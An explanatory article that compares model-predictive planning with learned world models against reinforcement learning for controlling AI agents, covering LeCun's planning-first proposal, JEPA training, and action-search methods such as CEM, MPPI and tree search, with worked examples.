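# Planning with a learned world model or reinforcement learning: which should control advanced AI?

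## What are planning with a world model and reinforcement learning?

Planning with a world model and reinforcement learning are two ways for an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to choose its actions. A planning agent uses a model to predict what each possible action would lead to, and searches through those predictions whenever it has to act. A reinforcement learning agent usually practises beforehand, with rewards for success, until it can go straight from a situation to an action. Both methods are decades old, but the choice between them has become more pressing now that neural networks can learn the predictive model from video and other raw data. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, want advanced AI systems to decide what to do mainly by planning.

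### The parts of an agent

The two methods share most of their vocabulary. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the positions of the pieces on a board. An action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action, the agent receives a number that rates the result. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this number a reward and try to maximize its total. Control engineers flip its sign, call it a cost, and try to minimize the total.

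A policy is a function that takes the current state and returns an action. A critic, or value function, takes a state and estimates the total future reward (or cost) from there. Agents use critics because an action that earns reward now can lead to less reward overall, as when a chess move wins a pawn but loses the game.

A world model takes the current state and a possible action and predicts the next state. Since a camera image contains thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to any given task, the model usually works on a compressed version. In *stable-worldmodel*, a paper on an open-source platform for testing such models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) divide a world model into an encoder and a predictor. The encoder compresses the observation into a short list of numbers. The predictor takes that list and an action and computes the list for the next moment. The space of possible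 lists is called the latent space.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, train the encoder and the predictor together on recorded observations and actions, with no rewards in the data. Training reduces the distance between the latent state that the predictor computes and the one that the encoder extracts from the next observation. On its own, this objective could be met perfectly by a useless encoder that maps every image to the same point, so they add terms that prevent such a collapse. One of these terms requires the latent states to carry enough information to recover the action between them. Models of this type, which predict a representation of the future rather than every pixel, are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs.

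A world model selects no actions by itself. Something else has to turn its predictions into behaviour.

### Model-predictive control

The standard way to do that is model-predictive control, or MPC, which repeats one loop:

1. Predict: starting from the present state, run the world model on many candidate sequences of actions. Each run produces a rollout, that is, a predicted sequence of states. The number of steps in it is the planning horizon.
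2. Choose: add up the cost along each rollout and pick the sequence with the lowest total.
3. Act: carry out only the first action of that sequence, or the first few.
4. Observe: read the sensors to find out which state really followed.
5. Replan: drop the rest of the old plan and begin again from the new state.

The method copes with imperfect predictions by making a new plan after each step, using the new observation to replace the predicted state with a real one. The planner that Sobal and colleagues built replans after every step by default. It searches for actions that minimize the distance in latent space between each predicted state and an image of the goal, summed over the horizon.

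*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers first developed MPC for power plants and oil refineries, although theorists had described the loop in the 1960s. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) traces the refinery version to Charles Cutler, who proposed it in 1969 and tried it in 1973, when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months.

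### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning comes in many forms. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, is one of the simplest, and it needs no world model. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

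Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update.

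The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally tries a random one because otherwise it might never discover a better action. With a finite table, Q-learning provably converges to the best values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table, and that guarantee no longer applies in general.

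### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, and the goal is cell 5. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is.

Suppose the planner has a correct world model, a horizon of four moves, and a cost equal to the distance from the goal in cells. With two choices at each of four steps, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences, few enough to check them all. Four moves right lead through cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a total cost of 6. Three moves right and then one left cost 8. Four moves left keep the robot against the wall and cost 16. The first sequence has the lowest total cost, so the robot makes its first move, to the right, and checks where it is. It then compares 16 sequences again from its current cell, whether it has reached cell 2 or is still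 in cell 1 because a wheel slipped. The slip delays it by one move.

Each decision requires 64 predicted steps. That takes little compute here, but each extra step in the planning horizon doubles the number of sequences, and a real robot arm has a continuous range of motions at each joint. Practical planners therefore use search algorithms that test only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

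The Q-learner begins with a table of zeros and no model. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and nothing otherwise, and each trial ends at the goal. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. In the first trial the robot has nothing to go on, and a random walk from cell 1 to cell 5 takes 20 moves on average. All the updates along the way replace zero with zero. Only the last move, from cell 4 into cell 5, changes anything: the entry for "right" in cell 4 rises to 0.5. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic clean, that the robot then walks straight to the goal in every later trial. The entries for "right" develop like this:

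| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

Value spreads back from the goal by one cell per trial, and the right move in the starting cell doesn't have the higher value in the table until after the fourth trial. From then on, though, choosing a move takes very little computation, because the robot only compares two stored numbers, whereas the planner needed 64 predictions.

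The comparison favors the planner in two ways. First, the planner was given a correct model, whereas in practice the robot would have to learn the outcomes of ten cell-and-move pairs, which it could do by exploring without a goal. Second, the planner's cost shows at every step whether the robot is getting closer to the goal, while the Q-learner gets no such signal until it arrives. If the planner's cost were instead 1 for every predicted state other than the goal, and its horizon were only three moves, all eight sequences from cell 1 would cost the same. A critic can break the tie by estimating the cost still to come after the last state of each rollout. When the planner adds this estimate, the sequence that ends in cell 4 has the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a critic, so the two methods are easy to combine.

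If the goal now moves to cell 1 while the robot is still in cell 5, where its last trial ended, one number in the planner's cost changes. The world model stays the same because the corridor has not changed. On its next decision, the planner finds that moving left four times has the lowest cost. Sobal and colleagues say that their system also needs only a new cost for a new task, with no retraining of the encoder or predictor. They tested this by reversing the sign of the cost, so that the agent had to avoid a place instead of going to it.

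The Q-learner is worse off than an untrained one. It steps left into cell 4, where the old entry for "right" is still 0.94, so it steps back. It gets no reward, and the entry falls to 0.66, which is still higher than the zero for "left". The robot can move back and forth between the two cells until a random exploratory move takes it further left, into cells where the old entries also favor "right". It has to lower those entries, find cell 1 by chance, and then spread value back along the corridor in the other direction.

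The simple table has this failing, but not all reinforcement learning does. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, next to the state. In the corridor, that means a separate set of entries for each goal cell. A robot can fill these from ordinary experience, since any walk that ends in cell 3 is an example of how to reach cell 3. If training covered both ends of the corridor, moving the goal from one end to the other changes only an input, and the policy needs no retraining. But such a policy cannot accept a task that its input cannot express. For example, if the only input besides the state is a cell to reach, no input can specify "stay away from cell 3".

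The planner's advantage also applies only when the goal changes. If someone rewired the motors so that the command "left" drove the robot right, the world model would be wrong in every cell, and the planner would have to relearn too.

### Three uses of a world model

In the corridor example, one agent consulted a world model while acting, and another had no world model. Many agents fall between these two and use a world model for practice.

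Dyna, an early design of this kind, adds a memory to Q-learning. The agent records what followed each action it has tried. Between real moves, it picks remembered state-action pairs at random and applies the usual update to them as if they had just happened. To finish its first trial in the corridor, the robot must have moved right at least once from each of cells 1 to 4, so its memory contains the whole route. If the random picks happen to come in the best order, three replayed moves are enough to spread the value from cell 4 back to cell 1, and "right" then has the highest value in all four cells after a single real trial.

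Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and co-workers, does something similar with neural networks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the fourth version on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. They first trained a world model to predict the video from the players' actions. Next they added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that scored progress on each task. The policy then practised inside the world model. It chose an action, the world model generated the next state, the reward model scored it, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy, with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitation policy. Without ever practising in the real game, the agent obtained diamonds there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

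The critic in such agents learns from a target that extends the one in Q-learning. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the target G for an imagined step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ [ (1 − λ) · V(t+1) + λ · G(t+1) ]

where r is the predicted reward, V is the critic's own estimate for the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0 the agent looks one step ahead and trusts the critic for the rest, much as Q-learning does. With λ close to 1 it counts the predicted rewards of the whole rollout and leans on the critic mainly at the end.

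Training in imagination moves the heavy computation to before the agent acts. Dreamer 4 still runs its large network on each new frame, because its policy takes the network's internal state as input, but it doesn't compare possible futures. Mistakes in the model, however, lead to mistakes in the policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how errors can build up over an imagined rollout and bias what the agent learns. A planner that searches the same model is exposed to the same errors when it chooses an action.

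### Two meanings of "reinforcement learning"

"Reinforcement learning" refers to both a problem and a family of methods for solving it. The problem is to maximise total reward in an environment that the agent does not fully know. In this broad sense, any method that solves the problem counts, so a robot that plans with a learned model is doing model-based reinforcement learning. Asking whether planning is better than reinforcement learning then compares one kind of method with the category that includes it.

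Sobal and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" more narrowly, for methods that use reward information, explicitly or implicitly, to train a policy. They call methods that search with a dynamics model for the best actions at the time of use "optimal control", and acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when the dynamics have to be learned. Maes and colleagues similarly distinguish optimising a policy over many trajectories from optimising a short action sequence at the time of use, and add that both aim to solve the same underlying control problem. LeCun co-wrote both papers, so the planning camp also uses the term in this narrow sense.

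In the narrow sense, there is a real disagreement about whether an agent should do most of its optimising before it acts or while it acts, and whether its goal should sit in a cost function that people can edit or in the trained weights of a network. But which side appears to be winning can still depend on how people define reinforcement learning. Dreamer 4 does no search when it acts, so in the narrow sense its success in obtaining diamonds in Minecraft is a success for reinforcement learning. Many people use "reinforcement learning" even more narrowly, to mean only model-free methods such as Q-learning, and would count the same result as a success for world models. Other systems fit neither side well. TD-MPC2, one of the baselines that Maes and colleagues include, searches when it acts but uses learned predictions of reward and value to guide the search.

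LeCun proposes using reinforcement learning only when plans do not turn out as predicted. His proposal makes sense only if "reinforcement learning" is read narrowly, because on the broad reading his planner would be doing it all the time.

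## What does the planning-first proposal say, and what does it leave to reinforcement learning?

On a slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning (RL) in favor of model-predictive control. He said they should use RL to adjust the world model or the critic, and "only when planning doesn't yield the predicted outcome". LeCun (2026) repeated this advice word for word on a slide in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University. Both slides also list three other popular families of methods to abandon, with no exceptions. One of these is generative models, which predict data in full detail.

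This leaves reinforcement learning a small role. It usually trains a policy, but LeCun doesn't propose using it for that. Correcting the world model doesn't strictly require a reward, because the agent can train on the difference between the state it predicted and the state it observed. Training the critic is closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, since the critic has to learn from experience how much cost tends to follow a given state. The slides don't specify how large a surprise has to be before learning starts. MPC already handles a slipped wheel by planning again from the new state, so the exception presumably covers errors that replanning can't correct.

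### From a cake to a recommendation

The advice grew out of a comparison LeCun made in 2016 at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the bulk of it, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in raw data, and supervised learning trains a model to reproduce answers that people supply.

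LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, estimated how much information a machine gets from each kind of learning. In reinforcement learning it predicts a single, occasional reward, which gives it a few bits for some samples. Predicting a human label gives it 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Predicting parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, gives it millions, though LeCun noted that these bits are unreliable. He said the comparison was "not a jab at RL", since his laboratory at Facebook used RL and had won a 2016 competition for programs that play the video game Doom. But he thought that model-free RL, though it worked in games, didn't really work in the real world.

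The cake describes how a machine should learn but doesn't settle how it should act. A developer could accept all three layers and still use the predictive model to train a policy with rewards, as the developers of Dreamer 4 did. LeCun made the case for planning separately, later in the same slides, where he described a standard procedure from control theory. It simulates the system under an initial sequence of commands, then adjusts the sequence bit by bit to improve the objective. He sketched an agent with a world simulator, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that predicts their cost. The agent's objective had a fixed part and a trainable part. The trainable part would use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from observed behavior, to estimate what the agent's human trainers value.

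In slides from October 2019, LeCun (2019) still compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. He called the bulk of the cake "self-supervised" learning, in which the machine learns to predict any part of its input from the rest. In an undated X post reproduced in Gold's *MPC Outshines RL in Trials*, LeCun wrote that he had been arguing for model predictive control (MPC) over reinforcement learning since at least 2016. The slides from January 2017 come close to supporting that claim.

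### The 2022 architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that he posted on OpenReview in June 2022, turned the sketch into a full design. The main parts were already in place that April, when LeCun (2022) presented them at a colloquium. The agent consists of:

- a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals;
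- a world model, which fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the states that a proposed sequence of actions would lead to;
- an intrinsic cost, a hard-wired function that rates the immediate "discomfort" of a state as a single number (for a robot, this might rise with a low battery or an overloaded joint);
- a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost;
- an actor, which searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost and also contains a fast policy;
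- a short-term memory, which stores states together with their costs;
- a configurator, which prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

The ICᵢ are the terms of the intrinsic cost, and the TCⱼ are the trainable terms of the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, and can change them to direct the agent to different subgoals. LeCun wants the intrinsic terms to be immutable so that the agent's behavior can't drift, and he includes guardrail objectives among them.

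In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. The agent doesn't know the reward function and can learn about it only by acting and observing the reward. In LeCun's design the cost function is inside the agent, so the agent can rate a state it has only imagined. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can also calculate how a small change in each planned action would change the total cost, by passing gradients back from the cost through the world model to the actions. A model-free learner has to estimate these gradients by trying many slightly different actions in the real world, which LeCun calls slow and potentially dangerous. For this reason, he considers his proposal closer to optimal control than to reinforcement learning.

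### Two modes and a shortcut between them

The agent can act in two modes, which LeCun compares to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, the policy maps the perceived state directly to an action, without using the cost or the world model. Mode-2 is the MPC loop, except that the agent has learned the world model and part of the cost, which a control engineer would traditionally have written by hand. The actor starts with a guess at the whole action sequence and improves it, following the gradient where the costs change smoothly and using other search methods where they don't.

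LeCun's agent has only one world model, which the configurator sets up for one task at a time, so the agent can plan only one task at a time in Mode-2. To free the world model for other tasks, the agent trains a policy A to reproduce its plans. It records the best action ǎ[t] that Mode-2 finds for each state s[t], then trains A to reduce the difference between A(s[t]) and ǎ[t]. Afterwards the policy can handle the task alone in Mode-1, or supply a first guess that shortens a new Mode-2 search. The agent can run many such policies at once.

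In this training, the policy learns to imitate the planner and uses no reward. In the five-cell corridor, the planner would find that moving right is best in cells 1 to 4, and the policy would learn to move right there. It would then choose moves as fast as the trained Q-learner, without needing its trials. Like the Q-learner, it could also choose the wrong moves if the goal moved, until the planner produced new examples.

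The critic learns differently. While the agent plans, the memory stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. The critic later retrieves a state from time τ and the intrinsic cost from a later time τ + δ, and adjusts its own output TC to reduce the squared error

‖ IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ) ‖²

so that it learns to anticipate the cost. More elaborate versions predict discounted sums of future costs. LeCun compares the procedure to the way a well-known reinforcement learning method, A2C, trains its critic. The states in memory can be real or imagined, and the critic can therefore learn partly from the agent's own simulations.

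For long tasks, LeCun also relies on hierarchical planning. In an example from both lectures, an agent in a New York office wants to get to Paris. Using a high-level world model that predicts in coarse steps, the agent determines that it has to reach the airport. The distance to the airport becomes the cost for the level below, where the agent plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels would plan in finer steps.

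LeCun doesn't know how the configurator could learn to break a task into such subgoals, and he calls this the most mysterious part of the proposal. He presents the paper as a plan for research, and warns that using gradients to search for good actions may be very difficult in practice and that building the whole design will probably take many years.

### The case in four premises

LeCun makes his case in scattered remarks across papers and slides. It comes down to four premises.

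1. Reinforcement learning needs too many trials. LeCun writes that a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down in a turn, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and can foresee a skid from everyday physics. To support this premise, an experiment has to count all real-world experience on both sides, including the data that went into the planner's world model. (The teenager, after all, arrives with some 17 years of it.) It also has to include model-based reinforcement learning, because LeCun grants that this could need considerably fewer trials than the model-free kind.

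2. A reward carries little information per trial. LeCun quotes an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain would need around 100,000 constraints per second to set them all, and only the senses supply that much. The corridor shows the same imbalance on a small scale: a first trial of 20 moves gives the Q-learner one nonzero reward, but it gives a learner of world models 20 outcomes to predict. Counting bits is not enough to establish the premise, since most of the bits in a video may be irrelevant to the task and a reward is always about the task. It takes evidence that learning to predict leads to better behavior for the same amount of experience.

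3. One world model serves many tasks. LeCun hypothesizes that humans and animals have a single, configurable world model and that this is how they share knowledge between tasks. In his post on X he claimed that MPC can solve new tasks zero-shot, given a good world model and a good task objective. The relevant test is to freeze a trained model, set tasks that were absent from its training, and compare the planner with goal-conditioned policies that learned from the same recordings. Someone also has to show that a good model and a good objective are available for the tasks that matter.

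4. Behavior is easier to direct through an explicit objective. In the 2022 paper, LeCun prefers writing an objective to programming the behavior itself, because it takes less engineering and because the agent can adapt when conditions change. That comparison doesn't touch reinforcement learning, which also starts from an objective. The relevant difference is that a planner consults its objective whenever it acts, while a trained policy consulted it only during training. The premise therefore needs evidence that people who edit a planner's cost get the change in behavior they wanted, and get it more reliably than people who retrain a policy.

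LeCun's premises about trials and information are reasons to learn a world model by prediction. They don't favor search over training in imagination, which also gets most of its knowledge from prediction and needs few or no real trials. His case for searching at the moment of action depends mostly on the other two premises, that the same model can serve a new task immediately and that people can change the objective without retraining anything.

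### Where other researchers stand

In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) agree that agents need world models to reason about possible futures, but they would use these models to train agents with reinforcement learning. LeCun complains that RL takes too many trials, so they would run the trials inside the world model, where a failed attempt uses only computation. They also object to model predictive control. A planner has to run its model repeatedly at every step, which takes a lot of computation and makes it slow to react when the surroundings change fast. It typically looks no more than 10 to 20 steps ahead, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step and the model's errors grow. A policy trained in simulation has done most of this computation beforehand, and it can learn from rewards that arrive much later.

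Xing and colleagues still want the agent to plan. Their proposed agent simulates many situations, actions and outcomes in advance and stores them in a cache. When it has to act, it consults the cache and picks the action with the best expected result. They present this as an alternative to a purely reactive policy, which is rigid, and to MPC, which requires constant simulation. Their essay only previews the design and leaves the results to a separate manuscript, so, like LeCun's paper, it is an argument about what should work.

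The two proposals overlap, because LeCun's agent also does some of its computation in advance when it trains a policy to copy its planner's actions. The planner's horizon and critic therefore limit what that policy can learn. A policy trained to maximize reward in the world model's imagined rollouts isn't limited by the planner's horizon, but throughout training it can find and exploit the model's mistakes. LeCun hopes to overcome the short horizon with hierarchical planning, which he describes in his 2022 paper as largely unsolved.

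Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argued with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in *Reward is enough* (2021) that the goal of maximizing reward could suffice to produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, in an agent that learns from its own experience. Such an agent can plan as one way to get more reward. LeCun disputes that reward is enough. He argues that if an agent trains its world model by predicting observations, it learns most of its parameters from those predictions, and reward plays a relatively minor role.

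This reply answers only part of the claim, because LeCun is talking about the signal that trains the network, while Silver and his co-authors are mainly talking about the goal that the behavior serves. In LeCun's own design, the agent chooses its actions according to a single number, the cost, even if that number contributes little to training the world model. The two sides do disagree about where the number should come from, since LeCun wants designers to build its basic terms into the agent, whereas in the usual reinforcement learning setting it comes from the environment.

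Sutton is hardly an opponent of world models, since he introduced Dyna. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the modern idea of a world model to two papers from 1990 that don't cite each other. One is Sutton's paper on Dyna. In the other, Jürgen Schmidhuber used neural networks to make the environment differentiable, so an agent could work out which of its actions had caused a result. LeCun names Dyna as a forerunner of Mode-2, but the replay that helped the corridor robot is closer to training in imagination. LeCun's planning by gradient has more in common with Schmidhuber's approach.

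The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas considers planning and reinforcement learning parts of one method. His textbook *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (2019), which LeCun cites as an extensive review, treats both as approximations to dynamic programming. Dynamic programming computes the exact value of every state by working backward from the end, which requires too much computation for large problems. The practical substitute is to train a critic in advance and combine it with a short search when acting, as in the corridor. On this view, a designer has to decide how much computation to do before acting and how much while acting, and the best split can vary by problem. LeCun's planner, with its trained critic, and TD-MPC2 both fit this scheme.

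Benjamin Recht, who studies control and optimization at the University of California, Berkeley, supports LeCun's distrust of model-free learning. He starts from simple problems for which theorists can calculate the best controller, such as systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and the action. In these problems, estimating the dynamics and computing a controller from the estimate generally takes less data than improving a policy directly from rewards. This supports using models more than it supports search, because in the basic linear problem the computation yields a fixed rule for turning each state into an action, which the controller can apply without predicting anything.

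### AMI Labs

LeCun has also founded a company, AMI Labs, on the planning-first view. In his lecture at Brown, he contrasted agents that rely on a policy alone with agents that plan. He put agents based on language models in the first group and wrote that AMI Labs' agents work by planning. The company's stated aims include agents that remember, plan hierarchically, solve new tasks zero-shot, and stay controllable and safe. Most of these goals were already on his slides in 2024, when he worked at Meta and "AMI" stood for "advanced machine intelligence".

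AMI Labs wants to model any source of data, and LeCun's examples come more from industry than from the household. He points out that a modern jet engine has over 1,000 sensors and an Airbus A380 has about 25,000. A world model that learned from such measurements could predict how the machine would respond to an intervention. Industrial MPC usually relies on far simpler models. The company is betting that the MPC loop will also work with a neural network model learned from raw data, and that it will extend to systems as complicated as human cells and organs.

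## How does a planner find good actions inside a learned model?

A planner that works from camera images compares latent states instead of the images, so what the encoder and predictor have learned limits how good its plans can be. Even with a good model, the planner has to find a good sequence of actions among countless possible ones.

### Training a JEPA world model

A JEPA world model learns from recorded observations o(t) and actions a(t). Its encoder and predictor compute the latent state z(t) and a guess ẑ(t+1) at the next one:

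z(t) = enc(o(t))

ẑ(t+1) = pred(z(t), a(t))

The prediction loss is the squared distance between this guess and the encoding of the real next observation:

L_pred = ‖ ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1) ‖²

The encoder produces both the input and the target, so researchers have to keep it from collapsing (mapping every image to the same point). They have several ways to do this.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided it by not training the encoder. They took DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a huge collection of images, froze its weights, and trained only the predictor. The world model can therefore represent only what DINOv2 captures.

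*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder but takes the targets from a second copy of it. The copy's weights are a moving average of the encoder's, and the loss never adjusts them directly. The encoder therefore can't lower its loss simply by moving the target toward the prediction. This works in practice, although theorists only partly understand why.

The model that Sobal and colleagues built, known as PLDM, relies on several extra penalties, each with a weight that someone has to tune. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced them with a single penalty called SIGReg:

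L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z is the cloud of points formed by all the latent states in a training batch. SIGReg projects this cloud onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much the distribution of points along each direction differs from a bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a cloud that matches the target distribution in every direction also matches it as a whole. A collapsed encoder puts all the points in one spot, which incurs a large penalty. In practice, only the weight λ needs tuning, compared with six settings for PLDM.

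The prediction loss covers one step, but a planner predicts several steps ahead by feeding the predictor its own output, so small errors build up. Assran and colleagues therefore added a second loss that compares a two-step rollout with the state the robot actually reached.

### The planning problem

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the actions vary. The planner encodes the current image as ẑ(0) and an image of the goal as z_goal. For any candidate sequence of H actions, it applies the predictor H times and arrives at a final state ẑ(H). It then has to solve:

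choose a(0), …, a(H−1) to minimize ‖ ẑ(H) − z_goal ‖²

where ẑ(k+1) = pred(ẑ(k), a(k))

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both use this objective. V-JEPA 2 adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. All three score only the end of the rollout, while Sobal and colleagues add up the distance at every step. Scoring only the end allows the robot to move away from the goal at first, provided it can complete the detour within the planning horizon.

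The planning objective doesn't measure anything that the encoder leaves out. When Maes and colleagues converted LeWorldModel's predictions for a robot arm back into images, the layout of the scene was right, but finer details such as the gripper's angle were partly lost. If the latent states don't record that angle, a planner can't reliably aim for a particular one.

### The cross-entropy method

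The corridor robot's planner could check every action sequence, but a robot arm's planner has to sample them. The most common procedure in this line of work is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which keeps a bell curve for each action in the plan. The curve's mean is the current best guess, and its spread sets how widely to search around that guess.

Suppose a puck is at position 0 on a line, the goal is position 2, and the plan consists of two pushes. The model adds each push to the position, so the cost is (first push + second push − 2)². Both bell curves start with mean 0 and spread 1. One round of CEM with six candidates might go like this:

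| Candidate | First push | Second push | Predicted position | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.56 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| E | −1.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 | 11.56 |
| F | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 4.41 |

1. Sample: draw the six candidates from the bell curves. (A is simply the current mean.)
2. Score: run the model on each candidate and calculate its cost.
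3. Keep the best: here, B and D.
4. Refit: set the new means and spreads to those of the survivors. The mean of the first push becomes (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8, with a spread of 0.4. The mean of the second becomes (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7, with a spread of 0.3.

The mean plan now takes the puck to 1.5, and its cost has fallen from 4 to 0.25. The next round searches a smaller region around this plan, so each new candidate has about a 19% chance of landing the puck within 0.2 of the goal, up from 4% in the first round. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the final mean, and the robot carries out the first part of it.

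Real searches are much larger. In tests on their stable-worldmodel platform, Maes and colleagues used 30 rounds of 300 candidates, with 30 survivors per round and a horizon of five model steps. That comes to 45,000 predictions per plan, although a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once.

CEM needs only a cost for each candidate, so it works even if the model is a black box or the cost jumps abruptly, as it can when a gripper touches an object. Longer plans and more joints enlarge the space of action sequences, so CEM then needs more candidates to find a good one. The spread of candidates can also shrink before any of them has come near the best plan. One remedy is to blend each new spread with the old one.

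### Path-integral sampling and gradient descent

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, also samples and scores candidates, but it doesn't divide them into survivors and rejects. It takes a weighted average of them all, in which candidate i has the weight

w(i) = exp( −(C(i) − C_min) / T ) / Σ exp( −(C(j) − C_min) / T )

C(i) is the candidate's cost, C_min is the lowest cost in the round, and the sum runs over all candidates j. The temperature T sets how strongly the average favors the best candidates. With T = 1, candidate B in the table gets 51% of the weight, D gets 42%, C gets 5%, and the other three share less than 2%. The new plan is a first push of 0.77 and a second of 0.66, close to the CEM result. Lowering T to 0.1 raises B's share to 88%.

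MPPI needs the same information from the model as CEM. The stable-worldmodel version keeps the spread the same in every round, so the search can't narrow too early, but it also doesn't converge on a precise answer. Both methods can fail because they average plans. If one good plan passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may run into the pillar.

Gradient descent improves a single plan through repeated adjustments, and LeCun's design uses it where the costs change smoothly. In the puck example, when both pushes start at 0, the cost initially falls at a rate of 4 per unit of either push. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises both pushes to 0.4 and lowers the cost from 4 to 1.44. The update takes one rollout and one backward pass through the model, whereas the sampling methods used six rollouts.

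Planning by gradient descent requires a differentiable model and cost, and the gradients have to be useful. In the puck example, the cost is a smooth valley, so every step leads toward the goal. With a neural network, the cost can have many small dips where the search gets stuck, and gradients become unstable as they pass back through many predicted steps. Zhou and colleagues found that CEM outperformed gradient descent in their experiments. A newer method, GRASP, solves for the intermediate latent states as well as the actions, so it can check all the steps of a plan in parallel instead of passing gradients through a long chain. Maes and colleagues say this makes it especially useful for longer horizons.

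### Tree search for discrete choices

Some agents choose among separate options, such as moves in a board game. CEM can handle these by replacing each bell curve with a table of probabilities and refitting it to the share of surviving plans that use each option. Gradient descent can work on the probabilities too, but the model then has to make sensible predictions for blends of actions, such as 60% left and 40% right, which no agent ever carried out.

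Tree search needs fewer predictions because many sequences begin with the same moves. The corridor planner made 64 predictions for its 16 sequences of four moves. Eight of those sequences begin with a move right, so they share the same first prediction, and a tree stores it once. Merging all the shared steps reduces the total to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 predictions.

The saving is far too small for a game like Go, with its hundreds of possible moves per turn. Monte Carlo tree search therefore grows only the promising parts of the tree:

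1. Start from the present state and keep following the branch with the highest score. The score is the branch's average value so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the branch more often.
2. At the edge of the tree, use the model to predict a new state.
3. Ask a critic how good that state is.
4. Update the averages along the path, and start again.

When time runs out, the agent usually takes whichever first move the search visited most. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games this way with a learned model. The model predicts only the rewards, values and promising moves used in the search, not what the board will look like. DeepMind trained MuZero with reinforcement learning, so it is an example of both approaches, like TD-MPC2.

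Tree search requires a manageable set of actions, a model that can predict one step from any state in the tree, and a way to evaluate unfinished action sequences, but it doesn't require gradients. A robot arm doesn't meet the first requirement unless someone divides its motions into a small set of options.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

DINO-WM showed that CEM could control simulated agents by planning with a frozen vision network and a learned predictor. Zhou and colleagues tested it on six kinds of task, including mazes, block pushing and rope handling, with no rewards or expert demonstrations. Assran and colleagues applied a similar approach to real robots.

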